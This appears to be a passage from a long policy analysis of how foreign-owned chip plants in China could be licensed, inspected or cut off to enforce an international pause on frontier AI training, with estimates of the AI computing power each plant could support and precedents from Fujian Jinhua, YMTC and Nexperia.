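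The coalition has the opposite worry about machines, because once Lam Research has installed an etching tool in Mod B, the coalition can't take it back if China resumes training, although it can refuse to maintain it. Spare parts, materials and service visits suit this kind of trade better because the plant keeps needing them. The coalition should be slowest to hand over new tools, which are probably what Samsung and SK Hynix want most.

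### How pause proposals treat chip plants

Published plans for an international pause mostly treat chip plants as places to inspect. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research. Under Article VI, an international technical body would monitor plants that make AI chips or might be able to, as well as plants that make "relevant hardware". It would track each chip from fabrication through sale and transfer to installation. Where monitoring is not feasible, AI chip production would stop. The treaty's executive council could also cap annual output so that no country had enough capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

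The draft leaves the definitions of an AI chip and of relevant hardware to an annex, partly because it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do. Much of the draft's effect on the plants in China would depend on that annex. TSMC's plant in Nanjing makes logic chips and might count as a potential producer. The memory plants would come under Article VI only if relevant hardware included memory. A definition that covered HBM but not ordinary DRAM would exclude the Wuxi plant as it operates today. Inspectors might still want to visit, to check that the plant had not begun making chips with the vertical connections that HBM needs.

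*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, comes closer to a bargain. It proposes that the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip plants negotiate limits on AI computation, overseen by an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stayed out, and could get technical help with managing their own AI systems. The reward for joining would therefore be access to hardware and expertise. Using tool licences for foreign-owned plants as a similar reward is an inference from the proposal.

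Both texts describe an agreement that countries choose to join, whereas an enforced pause would begin with China refusing to join. Licences for the plants could give China a reason to change its mind.

### A licence tied to inspections

Suppose the United States, Japan and the Netherlands issued matching 90-day licences for the plants, each covering 90 days' worth of parts. South Korea would have to join in, because the Wuxi plant depends on a processing step done in South Korea. International inspectors would report on day 60, and their finding would determine the next licence. These periods and quantities are only illustrative.

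| Inspectors' finding | Parts, materials and servicing | New machines |
|---|---|---|
| China is complying | Full quantity for the next 90 days | Replacements for worn-out tools; more after two years of good reports |
| China has refused or delayed an inspection | Half the quantity for 30 days, then nothing | None |
| China has broken the limit | Only what a safe shutdown needs | None |
| China is complying again | Full quantity within 30 days | The two years start again |

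Licences would renew automatically after a good report. That would answer some of Beijing's doubts, because officials in Washington could not let a licence lapse by failing to act on the application, as seems to have happened with Mod B. A government that wanted to stop a renewal would have to object openly and give evidence.

Inspecting the plants and verifying the pause would be different jobs. At the plants, inspectors would count parts, check for missing machines and look at what the lines were making. But an inspector in Wuxi couldn't tell whether a Chinese company was training a frontier model in a data centre a thousand kilometres away. The pause depends on inspections of data centres, which Beijing may find far more intrusive than visits to a Korean memory plant. If Beijing admitted inspectors only to the plants, the coalition would be rewarding it for access that doesn't show whether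 the pause is being kept.

Mistakes would also add up. If each quarterly inspection had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. Cutting off a plant by mistake would harm its owner and convince Beijing that complying had brought it no benefit, so inspectors would need time to check a reported breach before supplies stopped. A deliberate violator could keep training during that delay, and would gain more time if the plants had stockpiled parts.

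Political pressure within the coalition might do more damage than faulty inspections. If inspectors reported a real breach, cutting supplies would hurt Samsung and SK Hynix immediately, but would hurt China only as their output fell. Seoul would therefore have a strong reason to ask for the licence to be renewed once more. If Beijing expected Seoul to succeed, *n* in the inequality above would be almost as high as *g*, and the offer would be worth almost nothing. The coalition could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance to compensate the owners, perhaps from a common fund. The compensation would have to be large, given what even three months without Wuxi would cost SK Hynix. Seoul is unlikely to accept a licence that could stop the plant unless the other members have already agreed to share that loss.

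## How much AI computing the plants could support

A coalition would have little reason to compensate Seoul or send inspectors to Wuxi if the plants could add almost nothing to Chinese AI training. The plants make no leading AI processors, so what they could add depends on which other components China is short of.

Such comparisons often use the H100-equivalent, a unit based on an Nvidia accelerator that first shipped in 2022. The research group Epoch AI converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's (or 16-bit, for chips that can't do 8-bit). It estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The unit ignores memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates what Huawei's chips achieve in practice.

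### Storage from Xi'an and Dalian

A training run needs little storage compared with what these plants make. For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, including the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. One checkpoint therefore fills about 39 terabytes, and a hundred fill about 3,900 terabytes. The training text might add another 120 terabytes.

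A one-terabyte enterprise drive costs about 2,500 yuan ($375), according to Global Times. At that price, drives for the whole run would cost about $1.5 million, the same as 75 of Huawei's newest accelerators if each costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of accelerators, so a developer would buy the drives even if an embargo raised their price tenfold.

Xi'an could make that much flash in under half an hour. The plant makes about 7 million terabytes a month, assuming 100,000 wafers a month, 10 gigabits per square millimetre and a fifth of each wafer lost. Training on video takes far more space, but a video collection a thousand times the size of the text would need only about half a day's output.

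Data centres buy so many drives because they also store users' conversations, search indexes and company records. A developer under embargo could divert drives from those uses or buy from YMTC. So the Xi'an and Dalian plants could make Chinese AI services cheaper to run, but would hardly change the size of the models China could train.

### Ordinary memory from Wuxi

Wuxi's DRAM goes into the servers that feed data to the accelerators. If each server has eight accelerators and two terabytes of DRAM, which is typical, the servers for Huawei's whole 2026 accelerator output would need about 375 million gigabytes. Wuxi makes at least 260 million gigabytes a month, so it could supply that in about six weeks. This estimate assumes 185,000 wafers a month, a fifth of each wafer lost, and only the minimum density at which American rules class DRAM as advanced.

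CXMT could supply that too, since it processes more wafers than Wuxi, but Chinese phone and computer makers would then get less memory. Losing Wuxi would make servers more expensive in China, but AI developers could probably outbid other buyers.

Ordinary DRAM can also replace HBM in some accelerators. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, according to Epoch AI. The chip has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half that of the HBM in its sister chip, the 950DT. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of the 950PR this year, which would account for more than two-fifths of its total computing output. The Wuxi plant could make the memory for all of them in less than two weeks if it switched some lines to low-power designs.

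But CXMT already makes enough LPDDR for hundreds of thousands of these chips, so Huawei doesn't depend on Wuxi to make them. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte fetched from memory. Much of training is similar, but slow memory holds up reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate long answers piece by piece.

### From a DRAM wafer to HBM

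The larger worry about Wuxi is that someone might turn its DRAM into HBM. This requires a series of steps, mainly after the wafer is made but also during its production.

HBM needs specially designed DRAM chips with room for vertical connections called through-silicon vias. To make these, the plant etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, lines them and fills them with copper. It then glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds it down to a few tens of micrometres, thinner than most paper. It tests the chips, cuts them apart and stacks the good ones on a base chip that handles communication with the processor. In most HBM, tiny solder bumps join the layers. The plant tests the finished stack again, and a packaging company mounts it beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very dense wiring.

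The table combines what is known about Wuxi with Epoch AI's list of the tools used for stacking chips.

| Step | Can Wuxi do it? | Do export controls cover the tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the DRAM wafer | Yes, with the EUV step in Korea | Yes |
| Etch the vertical holes | No public sign of it | Partly: Lam Research's tools, but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Line and fill them with copper | No public sign of it | Yes |
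| Thin the wafer | No public sign of it | Limited restrictions |
| Cut and stack the chips | No public sign of it | No |
| Test the finished stack | No public sign of it | No, for the inspection tools listed |

The entries for Wuxi are inferred from where SK Hynix packages HBM. TrendForce, citing the Chosun Daily, lists the company's three packaging hubs as Icheon and Cheongju in Korea and West Lafayette in Indiana. Building a new line is slow even for SK Hynix, the market leader. It broke ground on another HBM packaging plant at Cheongju, costing 19 trillion won ($12.85 billion), in April 2026. TrendForce's *SK hynix Breaks Ground on P&T7 Advanced Packaging Fab in Cheongju* (2026) gives February 2028, 22 months later, as the target for the plant's wafer-level packaging line. Wuxi already has buildings, so fitting one out might be faster, but a Chinese operator would lack SK Hynix's experience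 and easy access to the controlled tools.

### China's HBM supply in late 2026

HBM is the scarcest input for Chinese accelerator makers. They stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out this year. Smuggling continues, and buyers pay several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

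In late October CXMT was about to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type that brought in most of the industry's HBM revenue in the second quarter. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's chips met specification, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of them said the chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3, in tests.

Stacking magnifies small differences in quality. Suppose a stack has twelve layers and a single bad one ruins it. If each layer succeeds 97 per cent of the time, 69 per cent of stacks work, but at 90 per cent a layer, only 28 per cent do. Reuters doesn't report at which step CXMT's chips fail, but a gap like this in the success rate per layer would be enough to explain the yields.

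Estimates of Chinese HBM output are hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI more recently estimated that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will supply enough for 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, or about a million stacks at four per chip. Even that looks high, given that CXMT was only starting limited HBM3E production in the autumn, unless it had been making older HBM for some time. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese memory maker produces HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei is shipping its own HBM but has not named the supplier.

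Production should grow quickly from this low base. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's projection that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM alone, which would be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

### What Wuxi could add as an HBM plant

A fully converted Wuxi would far exceed those figures. A bit of HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines*, so 260 million gigabytes of DRAM a month would become at most 87 million gigabytes of HBM. The smaller version of the 950DT carries 96 gigabytes, so that would be enough for about 900,000 accelerators a month. Each counts as half an H100, which makes the yearly total about 5.5 million H100-equivalents, six times Huawei's output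 for 2026 and nearly a quarter of Nvidia's.

SMIC could probably make the logic chips to go with it. Each accelerator has two logic dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 400 square millimetres, so if half the dies worked, SMIC would need about 25,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026.

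The calculation assumes the converted plant would work as well as SK Hynix's factories in Korea. At CXMT's yields, the total would fall by more than half. The plant would also need new masks, the stencils for printing a chip's circuits, and hundreds of tools for etching and filling the holes. Most of its wafers would still need the EUV step in Korea.

More DRAM wafers wouldn't help China much until it can reliably stack the chips into HBM. CXMT will devote only a tenth of its wafers to HBM by the end of this year. If it solved its yield problem, it could convert more of its own lines to HBM without using the Wuxi plant.

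The tools inside Wuxi therefore matter more to a coalition than the DRAM the plant makes. Equipment for filling the vertical holes with copper would be an early sign of conversion, because a plant making ordinary DRAM doesn't need it. Washington could leave that equipment out of the annual licence and still let SK Hynix replace worn-out tools on its existing lines.

### An upper bound for Nanjing

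Nanjing is a logic plant, so it could make the processors themselves. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre accelerator from 2017, shows what Nanjing's technology allows, because TSMC made it on a 12-nanometre process derived from the plant's 16-nanometre one. The V100 measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest die a lithography machine can print, and performs up to 125 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic.

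The estimate below assumes that Nanjing makes only chips like this on its 16-nanometre lines. It also assumes a yield, and a wafer count equal to the capacity TSMC planned when it announced the plant.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | Assumed | 20,000 |
| Candidate chips per wafer | π × 150² ÷ 815 − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 815) | About 63 |
| Working chips per wafer | 63 × 60% | About 38 |
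| Working chips a month | 37.8 × 20,000 | About 760,000 |
| Speed of each, in H100s | 125 ÷ 989 | 0.126 |
| Computing power a month | 756,000 × 0.126 | About 96,000 H100-equivalents |
| Computing power a year | 12 months | About 1.15 million H100-equivalents |

(In the second row, the first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the chips lost at the round edge. The 989 is the H100's speed in trillions of 16-bit operations a second.)

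That would exceed Huawei's estimated output for 2026 by about 30 per cent. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of the AI computing produced in China, so Nanjing's output would roughly match China's total domestic production. It would equal about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

A frontier cluster would be harder to match. By Epoch AI's totals, Nvidia's average chip this year is worth about 3.9 H100s, so an illustrative cluster of 300,000 such chips equals about 1.2 million H100s. Nanjing would need a year to match that, and the owner would then have to make 9 million slow chips work together, where a competitor uses 300,000 fast ones. As the number of chips grows, they spend more of their time waiting for each other. Huawei's largest planned system for this year links 8,192 chips, and traffic between distant chips already passes through several layers of shared switches.

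But China's existing clusters are small. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 were the size of the illustrative cluster, the Nanjing plant could match Horinger's capacity with less than a month's production.

The figure is an upper limit only for this design at this yield. A newer design with 8-bit arithmetic might do twice as much work with the same silicon, and a mature process might yield more than 60 per cent. The shortage of memory would affect the amount of AI computing more than either improvement.

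### Memory and electricity for the Nanjing chips

Each V100 carries four stacks of HBM, so Nanjing's monthly output would need about 3 million stacks. At that rate, China's stockpile of foreign HBM would have lasted just over four months. The V100's stacks are an older, smaller design that is easier to produce than today's, but CXMT would still have to make more stacks each month than SemiAnalysis expected it to make in all of 2026.

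Even if China had the stacks, it would get more computing power by putting them in Huawei's chips than by sending them to Nanjing, as long as HBM is scarce. Huawei's 950DT uses four stacks, the same as a V100, but is four times as fast. Two million stacks would be enough for 500,000 950DTs, which equal about 250,000 H100s. The same memory in Nanjing's chips would support the equivalent of only 63,000 H100s.

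A designer could get around this by leaving out HBM. The V100's memory delivers 0.9 terabytes a second, less than the 950PR gets from its cheaper memory. So a Nanjing processor with LPDDR from CXMT or Wuxi is technically plausible, and a coalition should take this version of the calculation most seriously.

Chinese developers have little reason to turn to Nanjing, an older foreign plant, for logic chips. An Ascend 950 has about as much silicon as a V100, so if yields are similar, 20,000 Nanjing wafers give about as much computing power as 5,000 of SMIC's. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to add four times that many wafers, 20,000 a month, of advanced capacity in 2027 alone. In its baseline forecast, Huawei's accelerators needed at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. Developers' incentives could change if the coalition cut off SMIC's spare parts while continuing to supply Nanjing, since SMIC's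 best lines would then decline and Nanjing's would not.

The chips would also need a lot of electricity. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, so one month's chips would need about 230 megawatts, or 340 if servers and cooling add 50%. With that overhead, a year's production would need about 4 gigawatts, the output of four large nuclear reactors. H100s would need less than a third of that to provide the same computing power. China builds power stations quickly and could probably supply the power, but sites of that size are hard to hide from satellites, which would help a coalition trying to verify a pause.

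### What would have to happen first

Nanjing can't switch to making AI processors immediately. A customer needs a finished chip design, which usually takes a year or more, and TSMC has to make masks for it. Wafers then spend about three months in the plant. Chips with HBM also have to be packaged on an interposer, which TSMC does mostly in Taiwan. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu have long experience and could perhaps take over this step, though large AI processors are among the hardest chips to package.

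TSMC would also have to agree to drop the plant's existing customers. It has no obvious commercial reason to do so, and an order for hundreds of thousands of very large chips a month would be hard to disguise as anything but AI chips. Smaller orders are easier to disguise. In 2024 Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI describes as a shell company. The US government put Sophgo on its export blacklist in January 2025, as part of a package of measures described in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025).

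The same package included a rule for contract chipmakers. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), officials presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre processor. The chipmaker then needs a licence to export the chip or to transfer it to a customer in the same country, as in a sale from Nanjing to a designer in Shanghai.

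As issued, the rule gives chipmakers three ways to overcome the presumption. First, they can work for a designer that BIS has approved, or one from Taiwan or an allied country that meets certain reporting conditions. Companies headquartered in China or with a parent there can't qualify. Second, TSMC can itself package the chip outside China and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Third, an approved packaging company can package the chip and make the same attestation. TSMC, Samsung, Amkor and ASE are on the approved list, but JCET and Tongfu are not. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

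These limits are loose for a plant like Nanjing. BIS calculates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the process's maximum density by the chip's area. TSMC's 16-nanometre process allows roughly 29 million transistors per square millimetre, and a single die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so the maximum count is about 25 billion. Every single-die chip from Nanjing's 16-nanometre lines would therefore pass, including one like the V100, and only a package with two or more large dies would fail.

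Overcoming the presumption doesn't by itself make a sale legal, because the ordinary performance limits and the blacklist still apply. But a processor as slow as the V100 appears to fall below the performance limits, and not every Chinese designer is on the blacklist. So without a licence, the rule would stop a Chinese company from having such chips made at Nanjing and packaged at JCET, but it might allow the same order if the chips went to Taiwan for packaging and then came back.

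BIS wrote the rule to stop customers from disguising much faster chips, and the gap hardly matters for that purpose. It would matter more in a pause, because the coalition would be trying to limit total computing power as well as the speed of each chip. The coalition could close the gap by extending the licence requirement at Nanjing to all data-centre processors for Chinese customers, whatever their transistor count.

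## How long the plants could run without their owners and suppliers

The output figures for Wuxi and Nanjing hold only if the plants stay in working order, which requires a steady supply of parts, materials and expert help. Much of that comes from the coalition's own firms. The longer the plants could run after a cut-off, the more Beijing would gain by seizing them, and the weaker and slower a cut-off would be as punishment for a breach.

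The owners don't publish their stocks of parts and chemicals, so any estimate has to rely on how the machines work and on what happened when other Chinese plants lost their suppliers.

### What a running plant uses up

A plant coats each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that takes the printed pattern, and builds up films from specialty gases and chemicals called precursors. Owners can't stockpile all of these materials indefinitely, because photoresist typically expires within about a year. The US-Iran war of 2026 gives a rough idea of how large the reserves are. It lasted 106 days and ran down suppliers' inventories of precursors and specialty gases, according to Chen's *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock* (2026). Some deliveries presumably continued during the war, so a complete cut-off would empty those inventories faster.

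The machines wear out too. The charged gas in an etching machine eats away the rings around the wafer, and a plant may have to replace them every few weeks. Lithography machines need new lasers. According to ChinaTalk, these come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, and an ASML engineer normally installs them. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate machines and change parts. Some experts think these machines would all fail within a year without that help.

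ChinaTalk doubts that repairs would stop if ASML left, because most of ASML's engineers in China are Chinese and hired locally. They could keep repairing the same machines for a new employer. Parts would be harder to find than engineers, although unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many of them, and Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply lasers.

Process recipes would be a smaller problem at first. The plant must hold working copies, so its engineers could keep running the existing process without help from head office in Korea. They would lack that help when yields fell for no obvious reason, or when they wanted to make a new product and needed new masks.

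Wuxi's output could fall more abruptly, because about 90 per cent of its capacity depends on the EUV step in Korea. If SK Hynix or the South Korean government stopped that step, Wuxi could still finish the wafers that had already been through it. A wafer spends roughly three months in a plant, so if the step comes halfway, those wafers amount to about six weeks of output. After that, Wuxi would have only its older lines, which can process at most 19,000 wafers a month.

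The times in this table are estimates.

| What the plant loses | First effect | Time until output suffers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV step in Korea (Wuxi only) | No new wafers on the main process | Up to three months |
| Photoresist, precursors and specialty gases | Lines stop at the step that needs them | Two to five months |
| Wearing parts | Lower yield, then idle machines | Weeks to a year |
| Toolmakers' engineers | No new installations; slower repairs | Immediate for new machines, months for old ones |
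| Software support and licence keys | Faults last longer; some functions may lock | Unknown |
| Head office's recipes and masks | No new products; yield problems persist | Several months |

Apart from the EUV step and the chemicals, most of these losses would lower output gradually. Suppose a chip goes through 620 steps, the number in the Samsung recipe that CXMT allegedly obtained. If each step spoils one chip in 10,000, about 94 per cent of the chips survive. If worn parts raise the failure rate to one in 2,000 per step, only about 73 per cent survive, even though every machine is still running.

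Broken machines add to the loss. If a step has 20 identical machines and 5 per cent of those still working fail beyond repair each month, about 15 remain after six months and six after two years. Engineers can slow the decline by stripping one machine to repair others. But the step with the least working capacity limits the whole plant, and a fab may have only two or three of some types of inspection machine.

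### Fujian Jinhua stopped and YMTC kept going

The fastest known collapse was that of Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company that had built a $6 billion DRAM plant in south-eastern China. In late October 2018 the US government barred American exports to the company and accused it of stealing technology from Micron, a charge of which a US court acquitted it in 2024. Applied Materials' staff left the day the ban was announced, and ASML's followed within days, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). Jinhua was then making about 5,000 usable wafers a month on a pilot line and was months away from full production of 60,000 a month.

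Fujian Jinhua relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC for its process technology. By January 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 UMC engineers at the plant had gone home, according to a Financial Times report in BusinessDay. Imported materials were running out, and people familiar with the situation expected production to stop by March, four to five months after the US export ban. The Chinese toolmaker Naura had kept shipping equipment, but this couldn't make up for the lost materials and engineers.

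Jinhua offered its site to any foreign chipmaker that would bring technology, according to KrASIA's *Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua reportedly seeks foreign 'white knight'*. In November 2022 Nikkei Asia reported that Huawei engineers were helping to restart the plant and refit it for logic chips, according to Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*. A stopped plant can therefore still become useful to China, though this one took four years.

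Jinhua was a new plant with a borrowed process and little time to build up stocks. YMTC was in a stronger position when Washington restricted American support for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, because it had its own process and had spent the preceding weeks trying to buy all the tools and spare parts it could. It probably got them, though this is unconfirmed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. The American toolmakers began withdrawing staff on 12 October (Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants*). KLA and Lam Research pulled out dozens of support staff and paused upgrades (SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*). YMTC also let some core employees with American citizenship resign, and TrendForce was doubtful about its prospects in *Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch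 Up may Fizzle* (2022).

Parts were a problem for YMTC. In 2023, soon after receiving $7 billion from state-backed investors, it was urgently working with Chinese toolmakers to copy components of its Lam machines, including the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place, according to Che's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC forges closer ties with domestic supplier*. By September 2024 it had switched to Chinese machines for many production steps but still relied on ASML and Lam for important ones, according to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024).

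YMTC has not published how much output it lost in the first months, but its market share later grew. It had 14 per cent of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026), up from an estimated 6 per cent or so in 2022. Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* reports that YMTC finished a new fab this year and plans two more.

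SMIC also recovered from the initial shock. Within days of the new rules, one analyst halved his forecast for its 2023 growth, according to Bloomberg's *US chip suppliers pull back from China's Yangtze Memory after Biden ban* (2022). Three years later, TechInsights' *Top-Tier 300mm Fabs Ramp Up Wafer Capacity in 2025* (2025) listed SMIC as one of the two companies leading China's expansion of 12-inch wafer capacity. Much of that expansion was in older processes, which the rules restricted less.

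The 2022 cut-off does not show that Xi'an could survive a full coalition cut-off equally well, because Washington acted largely alone. Dutch and Japanese firms kept servicing their machines in China, including the lithography machines, which are the hardest to replace.

### Nexperia's two halves

The Nexperia dispute shows what happens when a chip company splits from its Chinese operations. Nexperia makes simple chips, such as single transistors, in enormous numbers. Its wafers came from Hamburg and Manchester, and about 70 per cent of its shipments passed through a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan, in southern China. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government and an Amsterdam court restricted the control that Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had over the company. The Chinese side stopped recognising the Dutch head office, and on 29 October the head office halted wafer deliveries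 to Dongguan over unpaid bills, according to World Trade Scanner's *Nexperia China in Netherlands Seeks New Wafer Suppliers*.

Nexperia's Dutch side could still make wafers but had lost its largest packaging plant. It considered filling spare floor space at its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, according to van Gerven's *Nexperia ramps assembly capacity outside China* (2025). The Chinese side could package chips but had no wafers of its own.

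Stockpiles helped the Dongguan plant through the first weeks. Wingtech said the plant had delivered more than 11 billion chips since mid-October, equal to about seven weeks of normal output. In December Nexperia China told distributors it had secured local wafers for one type of power chip for all of 2026, Reuters reported. In March Nexperia China said it had begun making several of its parent's products on 12-inch wafers, which Nexperia doesn't make in Europe (Evertiq's *Nexperia dispute deepens as China unit launches independent chip production* (2026)). Around that time the plant was running at 60 to 70 per cent of capacity, using inventory, customers' own wafers and local substitutes, according to SemiMedia.

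The recovery took longer than the company had suggested, and Dongguan was still recovering almost 11 months after the wafers stopped. In April a representative said the switch to a Chinese supply chain was complete and that all wafers could come from China by the second half of the year, according to van Gerven's *Nexperia China shifts to full local chip production amid geopolitical split* (2026). But the unit's head said in September that the 12-inch wafers had only reached "risk production", an early stage before full qualification, in July and August. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* quotes the unit's head as predicting that supply for the three main product lines would be fully domestic by the end of 2026.

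Wingtech lost 406 million yuan ($60 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Its revenue fell by 94 per cent, partly because it lost control of the overseas business, so the figure doesn't measure Dongguan's output. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and the Chinese unit for an estimated $2 billion and has won an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). The split may become permanent. Wingtech says the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia have proposed separating the Chinese operations, though the officials deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

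Anyone who seized SK Hynix's Wuxi plant would have a harder task than Nexperia China had. Nexperia China's chips are simple enough for Chinese fabs to make the wafers, but no Chinese company could take over SK Hynix's EUV step, because none has an EUV machine. A seized plant would probably face lawsuits like Nexperia's if it tried to export, but the lawsuits would hardly matter if Beijing wanted the chips for use in China.

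### Switching machines off from a distance

In May 2024, Bloomberg's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the two companies had ways to disable the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan. The report concerned machines in Taiwan, whereas the four plants in China have no EUV machines. There is no public evidence that anyone can switch off those plants' older lithography or etching tools in the same way.

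Less dramatic methods seem more likely. A toolmaker can withhold software updates or let a licence key expire, and an owner can block staff accounts, erase recipes or take masks out of China. Any of these could stop a plant for days or weeks, and missing masks could stop production of a chip for months. Beijing could guard against most of them by sending in police and disconnecting the plant from outside networks before it announced a takeover. Korean managers who expected a seizure could also prepare, but if they were caught, that might provoke the seizure.

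### What Chinese toolmakers could replace in 2026

Chinese toolmakers have largely caught up with foreign suppliers in some of the manufacturing steps these plants perform most often. Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026) reports that they have narrowed the gap in etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing, and can charge 20 to 30 per cent less than established foreign suppliers. They remain behind in advanced lithography and some inspection machines. Deutsche Bank expects four of them (Naura, AMEC, Piotech and ACM Research) to win 25 to 30 per cent of China's $28 billion market for wafer-making equipment this year. If lithography and measurement tools are excluded from the market, Chinese suppliers' share could approach 40 per cent.

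This suits NAND plants best, because they depend heavily on etching and deposition. The Korean plants in China rely on Applied Materials and Lam for much of their etching. According to Reuters' sources, the two owners began testing AMEC machines when it became uncertain whether Washington would keep letting them import American tools. The owners now also worry about future limits on servicing and repairing the tools they have. Samsung denies that it has tested or considered AMEC equipment for its Chinese plant. After about two years, the tests haven't led to a decision on wider use, which suggests that even a willing owner needs years to adopt an unfamiliar machine.

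Chinese toolmakers would also struggle to build enough machines. Suppose a modern fab costs $20 billion, 70 per cent of that goes on wafer-making tools, and 70 per cent of those tools are of types that Chinese firms make well. Replacing that share at a 25 per cent discount would cost about $7 billion, roughly what Deutsche Bank expects the four companies to sell in China in a year. YMTC and CXMT want the same machines for their own expansion. So Chinese toolmakers could supply parts and individual machines within months, but replacing most of the tools in even one of the Korean fabs would probably take two years or more.

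### Two scenarios over two years

The table gives rough estimates of the plants' output, as a share of normal, in two scenarios. The estimates are based on the precedents and the plants' known weaknesses. In the first scenario, the coalition stops all supplies, including the EUV step, and the owners stay in charge. In the second, China takes control and the coalition responds with the same cut-off. A change of ownership would also end the plants' exemption under the MATCH Act.

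| | Xi'an and Dalian | Wuxi | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners stay, after one month | 90–100% | 50–100% | 90–100% |
| Owners stay, after six months | 40–80% | 10% or less | 40–80% |
| Owners stay, after two years | 0–30% | 0–10% | 0–30% |
| China in control, after one month | 30–80% | 30–80% | 30–80% |
| China in control, after six months | 30–70% | 10% or less | 20–60% |
| China in control, after two years | 40–80% | 20–60% | 30–70% |

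**If the owners stay**, the plants would run almost normally for the first month, except perhaps at Wuxi. Over the next five months, chemicals would run short and engineers would start taking parts from idle machines. Samsung and SK Hynix could delay these shortages by buying more now. They are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026), and newer machines should last longer without outside help. But annual licences limit stockpiling, and delivery times for important tools have grown, in some cases doubling to nearly a year (Chen's *Samsung, SK Hynix race to secure chipmaking tools* (2026)).

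An owner that obeyed the coalition would probably have closed most of its lines within two years. It could keep more of them open by using Chinese parts and machines, but Chinese toolmakers would then learn from its engineers. The coalition would have to decide early whether to allow that. If the owner didn't use Chinese parts and machines, few tools or documents would reach Chinese companies, though staff would leave for YMTC and CXMT as the work ran out.

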